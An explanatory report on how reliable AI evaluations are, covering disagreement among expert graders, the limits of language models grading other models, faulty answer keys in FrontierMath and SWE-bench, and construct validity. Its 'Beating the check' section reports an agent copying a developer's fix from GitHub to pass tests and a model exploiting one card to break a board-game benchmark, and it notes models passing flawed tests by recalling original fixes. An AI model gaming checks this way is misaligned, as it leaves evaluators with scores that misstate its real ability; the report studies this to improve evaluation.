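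Agreement also varied between models and was highest for the weakest, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Some of that agreement is due to chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders voting independently at that rate would agree 78% of the time. The automated grader matched experts less well on the more capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers. The figures also exclude 12 tasks that the automated grader could not grade reliably, for example because they required internet access.

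Even unbiased mistakes distort a win rate by pulling it towards 50%, and adding more tasks doesn't correct this. If a model's work is really better 30% of the time, graders who are right 82% of the time will give it a win rate of about 37%. The automated grader would give it about 40%.

### EuroExec: noisy grades, a steady ranking

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 open-ended questions about business decisions in Europe. The researchers, who work for the company Sovrano AI, recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each question had a checklist of five to ten requirements. Two experts independently marked every answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, and ranked the six answers. Grading one question took about five hours per person, and the study took more than 4,000 hours in all.

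Arnal and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two experts order about 67% of pairs the same way, which is close to the agreement in GDPval. The table also includes an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, which graded the same answers.

| Basis for ranking the answers | Two experts | AI judge and one expert | AI judge and experts' average |
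|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| General qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Experts agreed more when they scored with a checklist (the correlation r between two experts' scores was 0.52) than when they scored general qualities (r = 0.29). If experts' errors are unrelated, the average of k experts' scores has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would therefore take about four experts with the checklist but ten with the general qualities. Ten experts at five hours each would spend 50 hours on every question.

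An evaluator needs that many only to get a reliable grade for each answer. Even the noisy grades gave a clear ranking of the models when averaged over 413 questions, and about 100 questions would usually have been enough to separate each model from the next. The ten most lenient experts ranked the models in the same order as the full group. The ten harshest did too, except that they couldn't separate the top two.

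The absolute scores are less trustworthy. An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 on the general qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, while answers written by experts solved 92.4% of a 33-question subset. But those experts were answering their own questions and had written the checklists. They had revised each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a test model's answers met no more than 60% of the requirements. On the general qualities, which nobody had tuned this way, the experts' answers scored 4.33 and Fable 5's scored 4.14.

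Arnal and colleagues also tried BLEU and ROUGE, the word-matching scores, on 32 questions with expert answers. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average score for each answer, higher than the 0.29 between two experts. But neither metric ranked the models well. BLEU, for example, put Opus 4.8 first, although the experts placed it third. A metric can therefore correlate with noisy expert grades as well as another expert does and still rank models poorly.

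The AI judge did much better, and ranked all six models in the same order as the experts. Arnal and colleagues call its high agreement an artefact, because the judge gave the best models higher scores on the general qualities than the experts did and the worst models lower ones. But stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't by itself raise tau. A more likely explanation is that the judge was more consistent than any one expert. Its absolute scores were still off, since it marked every model lower on the checklist than the experts did, by as much as 10.6 points.

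Arnal and colleagues tested only one AI judge and acknowledge that other experts would have produced different numbers. They will also find it harder to add new models as they lose access to the original experts.

### Careless errors, unclear rubrics and real differences

Two experts may disagree because one was careless, because the rubric was unclear or because they hold different professional standards. More graders are the best remedy for carelessness, because if a tired lawyer skips a page, two others are unlikely to skip the same one. In the GDPval example, a majority vote of three experts would be right 92% of the time instead of 82%, and the model whose true win rate is 30% would score 33% instead of 37%. Having experts regrade some outputs without telling them shows how often they contradict themselves.

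An unclear rubric needs rewriting. If half the lawyers on a panel take "identifies the main risks" to mean legal risks and half include financial ones, a larger panel will produce a stable average of two different measurements. Graders can find the problem by marking a few outputs separately and discussing the differences. Training can then teach everyone the agreed meaning. In the astronomy pilot in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers agreed on only 41–44% of labels, with a kappa of 0.17. The paper proposes using fewer labels, defining them by conditions that a reader can check, and measuring human agreement before testing any automated grader.

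Experts who are careful and understand the rubric can still disagree because their professional standards differ. One lawyer may accept a memo that covers only serious risks, while another wants every risk listed. Training both to follow one view would raise their agreement without showing that the view is right. Adding more graders would give a better estimate of how many lawyers would accept the memo, but it wouldn't show which view is right either. Discussion helps if one lawyer has noticed something the other missed, but it may also lead a junior lawyer to defer to a senior one, so it is safer to record separate grades first. An evaluator can also choose whose standard to apply, as Epoch AI does when it grades models as it would its own employees.

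*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looked for these causes in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one rubric item applied to one response. Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individuals explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers cut disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

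Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where only the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. This suggests that clearer tasks can reduce disagreement even in a field full of hard judgments. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of the rest was individual inconsistency and how much was real difference of opinion.

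### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

If experts disagree about a memo, an automated grader that contradicts one of them may simply agree with another. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* concludes more strongly that nobody can validate a grader, human or model, when no standard exists. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues numerically that when labels are about 60% certain, any person or model has an expected accuracy of about 60% and almost no chance of scoring above 80% on 100 or more items. An expert and a novice may then look equally good. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score of 0.71 as a grader on HealthBench largely to disagreement among the physicians.

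Disagreement among experts limits how well a grader can score, but a grader can still agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each memo in a set would pass with 70% of lawyers. Two lawyers chosen at random agree on 58% of the memos (0.7² + 0.3²), but a grader that passes every memo agrees with a randomly chosen lawyer on 70%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, demonstrated this by simulating two noisy graders and training a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The model's kappa with the graders was about 0.35, while the graders' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model did better because it always chose the likelier label, whereas the graders sometimes chose the other one by chance. It lost this advantage when it had too little of the information the graders used.

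In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model pipeline agreed with three domain experts on 95.7% of labels, while the experts agreed with one another on 92.6%. EuroExec's AI judge agreed more closely with the experts' average than with individual experts.

Averaging several experts' grades raises the limit on agreement further because it removes some of their individual errors. Under the assumptions used for GDPval, a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, but with a majority of three 92% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader would improve only from 66% to 70%, so a larger panel would make its weaknesses easier to see. A fourth expert would agree with the same majority 77% of the time. Comparing this with the grader's 70% is fairer than using the original five-point gap, because both are tested against the same standard. HealthBench's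 data rarely allow this comparison, since 94% of cases have grades from only two physicians, and there is no majority when they disagree.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. That bound can't be relied on if the model shares the experts' mistakes. If lawyers and a model grader both overrate confident writing, they will agree that many bad memos are good, and hiring more lawyers with the same weakness won't help. An evaluator can test for this by planting known errors in some memos and counting how many the lawyers miss.

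## Can a model grade a model as good as itself or better?

A model grader often shares the mistakes of the model it grades, since two models trained on much the same text are likely to overlook the same things. For example, a grader that overlooks the danger in a clause letting the landlord end a lease early will pass a memo on the lease that doesn't mention the clause. The grader may also fail a good memo because the grader is wrong about a point of law that the memo gets right. Such failures become more common as the tested model improves relative to the grader. Evaluators most want to test newly released models, which may be better than every available grader.

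Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The corrected score is still right on average.

### How a weaker grader can reverse a ranking

Suppose a grader marks a model's answers to 100 true-or-false questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. On the 15 questions that A gets wrong, the grader is wrong too, and with only two options their answers must match. The grader therefore gives A a score of 95, B a score of 90, and a perfect model a score of 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when the questions have two options and the tested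 models get right everything the grader does.

Real models' mistakes don't overlap so neatly, but the effect can still be large. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models from July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Although 79% of those answers were right, the ranking differed substantially from the one based on the correct answers. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, left the ranking almost unchanged. Random mistakes affect all models in much the same way, whereas a grader that shares a model's mistakes favours that model by marking them as correct.

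A grader can agree with experts on most outputs and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on a share r of a model's outputs, it can overstate or understate that model's score by up to 1 − r. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by two points or less, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on each model's outputs.

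### Where the limit of one half comes from

The theorem covers evaluations in which each output has a true pass-or-fail grade from an expert and a pass-or-fail verdict from a grader. Three numbers describe how these relate:

- b is the tested model's true pass rate.
- p is the share of good outputs that the grader passes.
- q is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails.

The grader agrees with the experts on a share bp + (1 − b)q of outputs. The evaluator has grades from both the experts and the grader for a random sample of outputs, and grades from only the grader for many more. A debiasing method is any rule that turns these grades into an estimate of b that is right on average, whatever the values of b, p and q.

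Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how small the variance of an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no debiasing method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Even with unlimited automated grades, that method reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the automated and expert grades.

They then find the largest ρ² that a grader can reach if its agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than b. In the best case, agreement equals b and the grader catches every bad output, which gives:

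ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b)

If a grader's accuracy is no higher than the tested model's pass rate, it can save at most 17% of expert labels at a pass rate of 60%, 38% at 80% and 44% at 90%. This limit rises towards 50% as the tested model approaches perfection, but never reaches it. For example, if 90 of a model's 100 memos are good, the best such grader fails all ten bad memos and ten good ones. It is right about 90 memos, but half of the memos it fails are good.

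A grader that passed everything would also judge 90 of those memos correctly. The theorem therefore covers graders that are no more accurate than one that passes everything. That accuracy can be hard to exceed, because when a model passes 95% of its tasks, a grader has to be right more than 95% of the time to do better.

In the $10,000 example, a correlation of 0.8 gave a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.7 for experts alone. At the theorem's limit of ρ² = 1/2, the best plan is for the model to grade about 475 outputs and for experts to grade about 152 of those as well. The standard error rises to 3.3 points, and the saving falls from 33% to 21%. Even a 21% saving is optimistic here, because the pass rate in the example is 50%. At that pass rate, a grader that only just met the theorem's condition would be right half the time and save nothing. To reach ρ² = 1/2, a grader that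 passes half the outputs would have to agree with the experts on about 85% of all outputs.

The limit falls to 11% of the labels for the true-or-false questions described earlier, where the tested model gets right every question the grader gets right. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could save up to three quarters of the labels, and one that makes a quarter as many could save up to seven eighths. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail improves the estimate, but prediction-powered inference still can't save more than half the labels when the grader is no better than the tested model.

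Dorner and colleagues also used real grades to calculate the largest possible savings in labels. On MMLU, graders such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet could have saved more than half the labels only when the tested model was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker, and the savings were often far smaller. On MT-Bench, the set of chat questions, GPT-4 came close to saving half for some models but never reached it. These graders are now obsolete, but the theorem applies equally to their successors because it depends on how accurate a grader is relative to the tested model.

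### Consistent and wrong

Many evaluators judge a grader by how often it agrees with people or repeats its own verdicts. Norman and colleagues tested both measures with 21 graders and about 541,000 judgments. The graders chose the better answer in each pair from three benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

On MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than exact match, the share of verdicts that matched the human label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched 84.9% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if two graders agreed on half the pairs by chance.

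Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the exact-match figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, but 66% when they were included. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, close to the values Norman and colleagues found. An evaluator who reads that a grader "agrees with humans 85% of the time" should check whether that figure includes ties.

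The choice of benchmark mattered even more. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a grader that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at finding the correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) write in *JudgeBench* that they built the benchmark partly because stronger graders are needed as models' answers become more sophisticated.

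Repeating an evaluation shows only whether the same input produces the same verdict. A grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but it would be right only half the time if the order was random. Qwen 3 8B, one of the study's two consistent but biased graders, had a milder form of this position bias. It repeated its verdicts more reliably than any of the other graders, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%.

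Position bias is fairly easy to deal with because the evaluator controls the order of the answers. Grading each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes most of the bias, but doubles the cost. Swapping the order doesn't correct errors that depend on the content. If a grader overrates confident but false claims, it will make the same mistake in either order.

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, was small. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. But the test used a single prompt and didn't compare answers of equal quality, so it can't fully separate a preference for length from real differences in quality. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the graders' built-in reasoning, and the results might differ with full reasoning.

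### Shared errors and self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Epoch AI observed it in tests on its own work. It can arise because a grader rewards a familiar style, or because related models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied these shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

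Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key. Each of these graders overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Some graders also gave a large advantage to other models from their own company. The graders never read any prose in this test, so it can't detect a preference for a familiar style, and self-preference could be greater in essays or memos.

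Using a grader from another company helps a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An evaluator testing a leading model will usually want another leading model as the grader, and such pairs are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

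### Specialist fields and less common languages

A grader may also know too little about the subject. The evidence for specialist fields is mixed. A blog post, tianpan.co's *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), reports 64–68% agreement between models and people in areas such as dietetics, mental health and legal reasoning, well below agreement between experts, but this is weak evidence because the post is a second-hand summary. Direct studies of finance, law and business decisions, including the one by Arnal and colleagues, were more favourable to model graders.

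Languages with little training data are a clearer problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the graders too much. Only one of the papers combined verdicts from different graders. Qualified people are hard to find for these languages, which makes model grading especially tempting but also makes the grader's mistakes harder to discover.

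### When the grader has an advantage

The theorem assumes that the grader's verdicts are no more accurate than the model's work. If checking is easier than solving, a weaker model can grade accurately enough that the limit doesn't apply, as Dorner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model fails 20% of its tasks but a grader misjudges only 5% of the outputs. The grader makes a quarter as many mistakes, so it could in theory reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to seven eighths.

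Some grading is easier than the task being graded. For example, deciding whether an answer contains someone's personal details takes less ability than writing the answer. Biskupski and Kleber found that Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, closely matched human labels on basic safety and quality checks, even though some of the outputs came from larger models such as GPT-4o. The CRED results suggest that the best models can also find most single errors in economics papers.

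But a grader doesn't always use the ability it has. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions that it could solve when asked separately. Asking for more reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. When Kohli had nine graders reason step by step about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and their errors became more alike.

Checking an output against something outside the model is more promising. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys graders that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of a single reading of the output. Such a grader could look up every clause cited in a lease memo and compare the clause's wording with the memo's description. This should catch invented clauses, but it may not help the grader decide whether a risk is serious enough to mention.

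A rubric or reference answer can also make a grader more accurate than the model it grades. A grader with a list of the lease's five main risks only has to recognise them in the memo, while the tested model has to find them. A separately worked solution helped GPT-4 in the same way when it graded answers to the MT-Bench maths questions. The theorem does not apply in these cases because an expert, or a separate attempt at the problem, has supplied knowledge the grader would otherwise lack.

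A capable grader doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a high effort setting and with instructions not to read the rubric too literally. Unstated conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters could all have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects. Grading by rubric can also underrate a model that is better than the rubric's author. If a lawyer's rubric lists five risks and a model's memo identifies a sixth that the lawyer missed, a grader that follows the rubric will give no credit for it.

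Training a grader for the job can also give it an advantage. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that fine-tuned graders can outperform leading general models while being smaller and less prone to common biases. Where there is plenty of suitable training data, such a grader could exceed the tested model's accuracy, in which case the theorem would not apply. But the data comes from existing models, and a new model may make mistakes that do not appear in it.

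### Why more graders add so little

A panel of different models would help if its members made different mistakes. In Kohli's main test, nine graders from seven model families were each right about two thirds of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 72.0%.

All nine graders gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two graders came from different companies. One of these pairs was Claude and Gemini. More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped, even when they used the correct answers to weight the graders.

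Adding graders to a panel soon stops helping. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 graders on the same kinds of task were still worth only about two independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation between errors, 0.21 on average, so their ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent votes. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

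Choosing graders that make different mistakes can make a panel slightly more accurate. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the most accurate graders with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse, by the study's measure, and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. However, finding the right replacements required items with known answers.

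A panel's majority vote is another automated grade, so the theorem applies to it however many members the panel has. The limit of one half still holds unless combining the votes cancels enough errors to make the panel more accurate than the tested model. The evidence suggests that this is hard to achieve with leading models that resemble one another.

### Using the labels differently

The limit also depends on which outputs the experts grade. In a revised version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues specify that the limit applies when the evaluator samples at random, without adapting the sample to the outputs. Active testing avoids this assumption by using a second model, one that takes little compute to run, to choose the items most worth labelling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), this usually gave more accurate estimates than random sampling, even when the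 second model was much smaller than the one under test. But it worked poorly in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter model chose the items for testing another of the same size on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

Sorting the outputs into groups before sampling does less to get around the limit, because the theorem still applies within each group. A grader that is weaker overall could be stronger on some subjects and save more than half the labels there. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 subjects in MMLU and found none where GPT-4 did this when grading two stronger models.

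The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the grader beyond what the sample shows. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. If an evaluator knew from earlier work that a grader passes between 5% and 10% of bad memos, that knowledge could replace some new expert labels. But these rates can change when the tested model changes, as they did in Fiedler's biology questions, and that would bias the estimate.

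All these methods rely on the expert grades being correct. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human graders, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the tested model can't cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half either. If the model is also better than the experts, their grades can no longer remove the bias. An evaluator then needs another source of truth, such as a proof checker, a laboratory result or the outcome of a forecasted event.

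## Do automatically checked scores reflect real ability?

A proof checker or a set of program tests doesn't share a language model's tendency to miss certain errors, and it always gives the same output the same verdict. But someone has to write the answer key or the tests, and a mistake in them produces the same wrong verdict in every run. Even with a correct key, a model may pass the check without doing good work, or the tasks may cover much less than the ability people claim they measure. Each of these faults is a bias, so adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct it.

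### FrontierMath's wrong answers

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch has published only 12 problems, to keep the rest out of training data. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

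Software grades the solutions, so no mathematician is needed. The model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens, before submitting a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The grading software runs this function for up to 30 seconds and gives one point if the answer is right and zero otherwise.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people review the set thoroughly, and the version it released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. It changed or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

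One model's score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 73% after Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If right answers to all 19 had previously been marked wrong, even a perfect model could have scored no more than 62% on the old version. Solving all 12 corrected problems would have raised this model's score only to about 70%, so part of the rise probably came from rerunning the model. But chance can't explain most of the rise, because the standard error for a score of 35% on 50 problems is 6.7 points, which puts the top of the usual 95% interval at about 48%.

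Much easier tests also have errors in their answer keys. According to a December 2026 preprint, the key was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so those errors alone would change a score by less than half a percentage point. That is too little to matter for most purposes, but the count covers only disputed questions, and the leading models' scores are often within two points of one another.

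### Tests written for somebody else's fix

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses program tests instead of an answer key. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has already resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. Software then runs tests that the model can't see, and the patch must pass all of them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check that the patch fixes the issue. The others already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

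The tests that came with the original pull request checked one developer's fix, so they can fail a different fix that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. In another task, the developer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

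OpenAI had already tried to remove tasks like these. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and serious flaws turned up in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that weren't requested.

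That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that relied only on what it was given would therefore be unlikely to score above about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so flawed tasks may account for most of the remaining failures.

Some models passed the flawed tests because they had memorized the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added it. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. A model that has seen the developer's solution can therefore pass a flawed test that rejects a good solution another model worked out itself. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified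 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

It later withdrew that recommendation. Leading models' scores on the successor's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

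The model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Its score means about 587 passes, but the engineers found no fault with only 482 tasks, so at least 105 passes were on tasks they had called broken. In about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers said the main problem was that the tests check too little and let incomplete fixes through. On the remaining 36 or more, the model probably guessed or remembered the unstated requirement. Errors in tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

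### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even well-designed tests check only what the code does. Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with maintainers' standards.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without more work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing patch would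 take 26 minutes on average. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours on a task, so the agent may still have saved time.

Four passing patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

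The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The pass rate on the tests was still about 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

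Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which matter less to a firm that wants a working prototype. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the issue, which the tests should have caught. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

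METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on whether the tests reject valid patches. When the maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only one issue out of 27. But METR counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, while OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject code that works. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that a model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely. Both can be right. SWE-bench Verified would then fail some working code and pass a good deal of code that maintainers would reject, and these errors would cancel out in the overall score only by chance.

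### Beating the check

A model can also pass a check in a way the evaluator didn't intend. In METR's first study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's fix on GitHub and copied it. The tests would have passed the copied code. METR noticed the copying only because its researchers were reading the patches by hand, and it excluded those runs.

Cheating is harder to define when the model keeps to the rules. Epoch built EBR-bench to measure whether models get better with practice. An agent plays *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game, ten times and can keep notes between games. Its score is the share of 21 objectives it achieves in the better of its last two games. An experienced person takes two to four hours per game, and the best human player has achieved all 21 objectives. When Epoch launched the benchmark in July 2026, the models' scores stayed roughly flat however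 often they played (Epoch AI, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than any earlier model. It built its strategy around a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, such as managing fatigue and planning efficient routes. Earlier models had used the card but had not used it to full effect. Stewart (2026) calls this "a creative way to break our board game benchmark" in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

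Whether the score was wrong depends on what it was meant to measure. The strategy was legal, the best human player had also used it, and discovering it could count as learning from experience, which the benchmark is meant to test. But Epoch wanted to know whether models could master a complicated game with many parts, and a model can win with one strong card without doing so. Epoch banned the card in September 2026 and replaced some recent models' scores with results from games without it, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

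Changing the rules can make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch ran several other leading models with the ban and found no significant drop, so it believes the older scores are still valid. It also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed, which will show how much of a model's score depends on the card. The ban removes only one shortcut, though, and a stronger model may find another.

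### When the test is narrower than the claim

A score can misrepresent an ability even if every answer key is correct and no model takes a shortcut. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, such as reasoning or medical knowledge. In the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define that ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, and explain why the score supports their claims. They also recommend studying the errors models make. If a model fails a maths question because it put the answer in the wrong format, the error is evidence of how well it follows instructions rather than how well it does maths.

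FrontierMath is narrow because it asks for definite answers that software can compare with a key, while research mathematicians mostly have to prove things. A model might find the right number from a pattern in small cases without being able to show that the pattern always holds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that requires proofs. It has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, each with a formal statement in Lean. A model has to prove or disprove the statement within a fixed budget, so there is no answer key that could be wrong, and a lucky guess earns nothing. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose problems worth solving, which is also part of a mathematician's work, because the mathematician Thomas Bloom had already chosen them.

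In biology, the gap between a test and the real task matters for safety. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialisms. The test does not measure how much such a model would help a novice in a laboratory, so a high score may not mean that the novice would do very well there.

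A randomised trial published in 2026 tested that expectation. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on biology tasks, either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The test measures how well a model answers an evaluator's precise questions. In the trial, a novice had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, judge the advice and carry it out by hand. These are different tasks, so the trial doesn't show that the test's answer key was wrong. A high score on the test may be necessary but isn't sufficient for a model to be useful in the laboratory.

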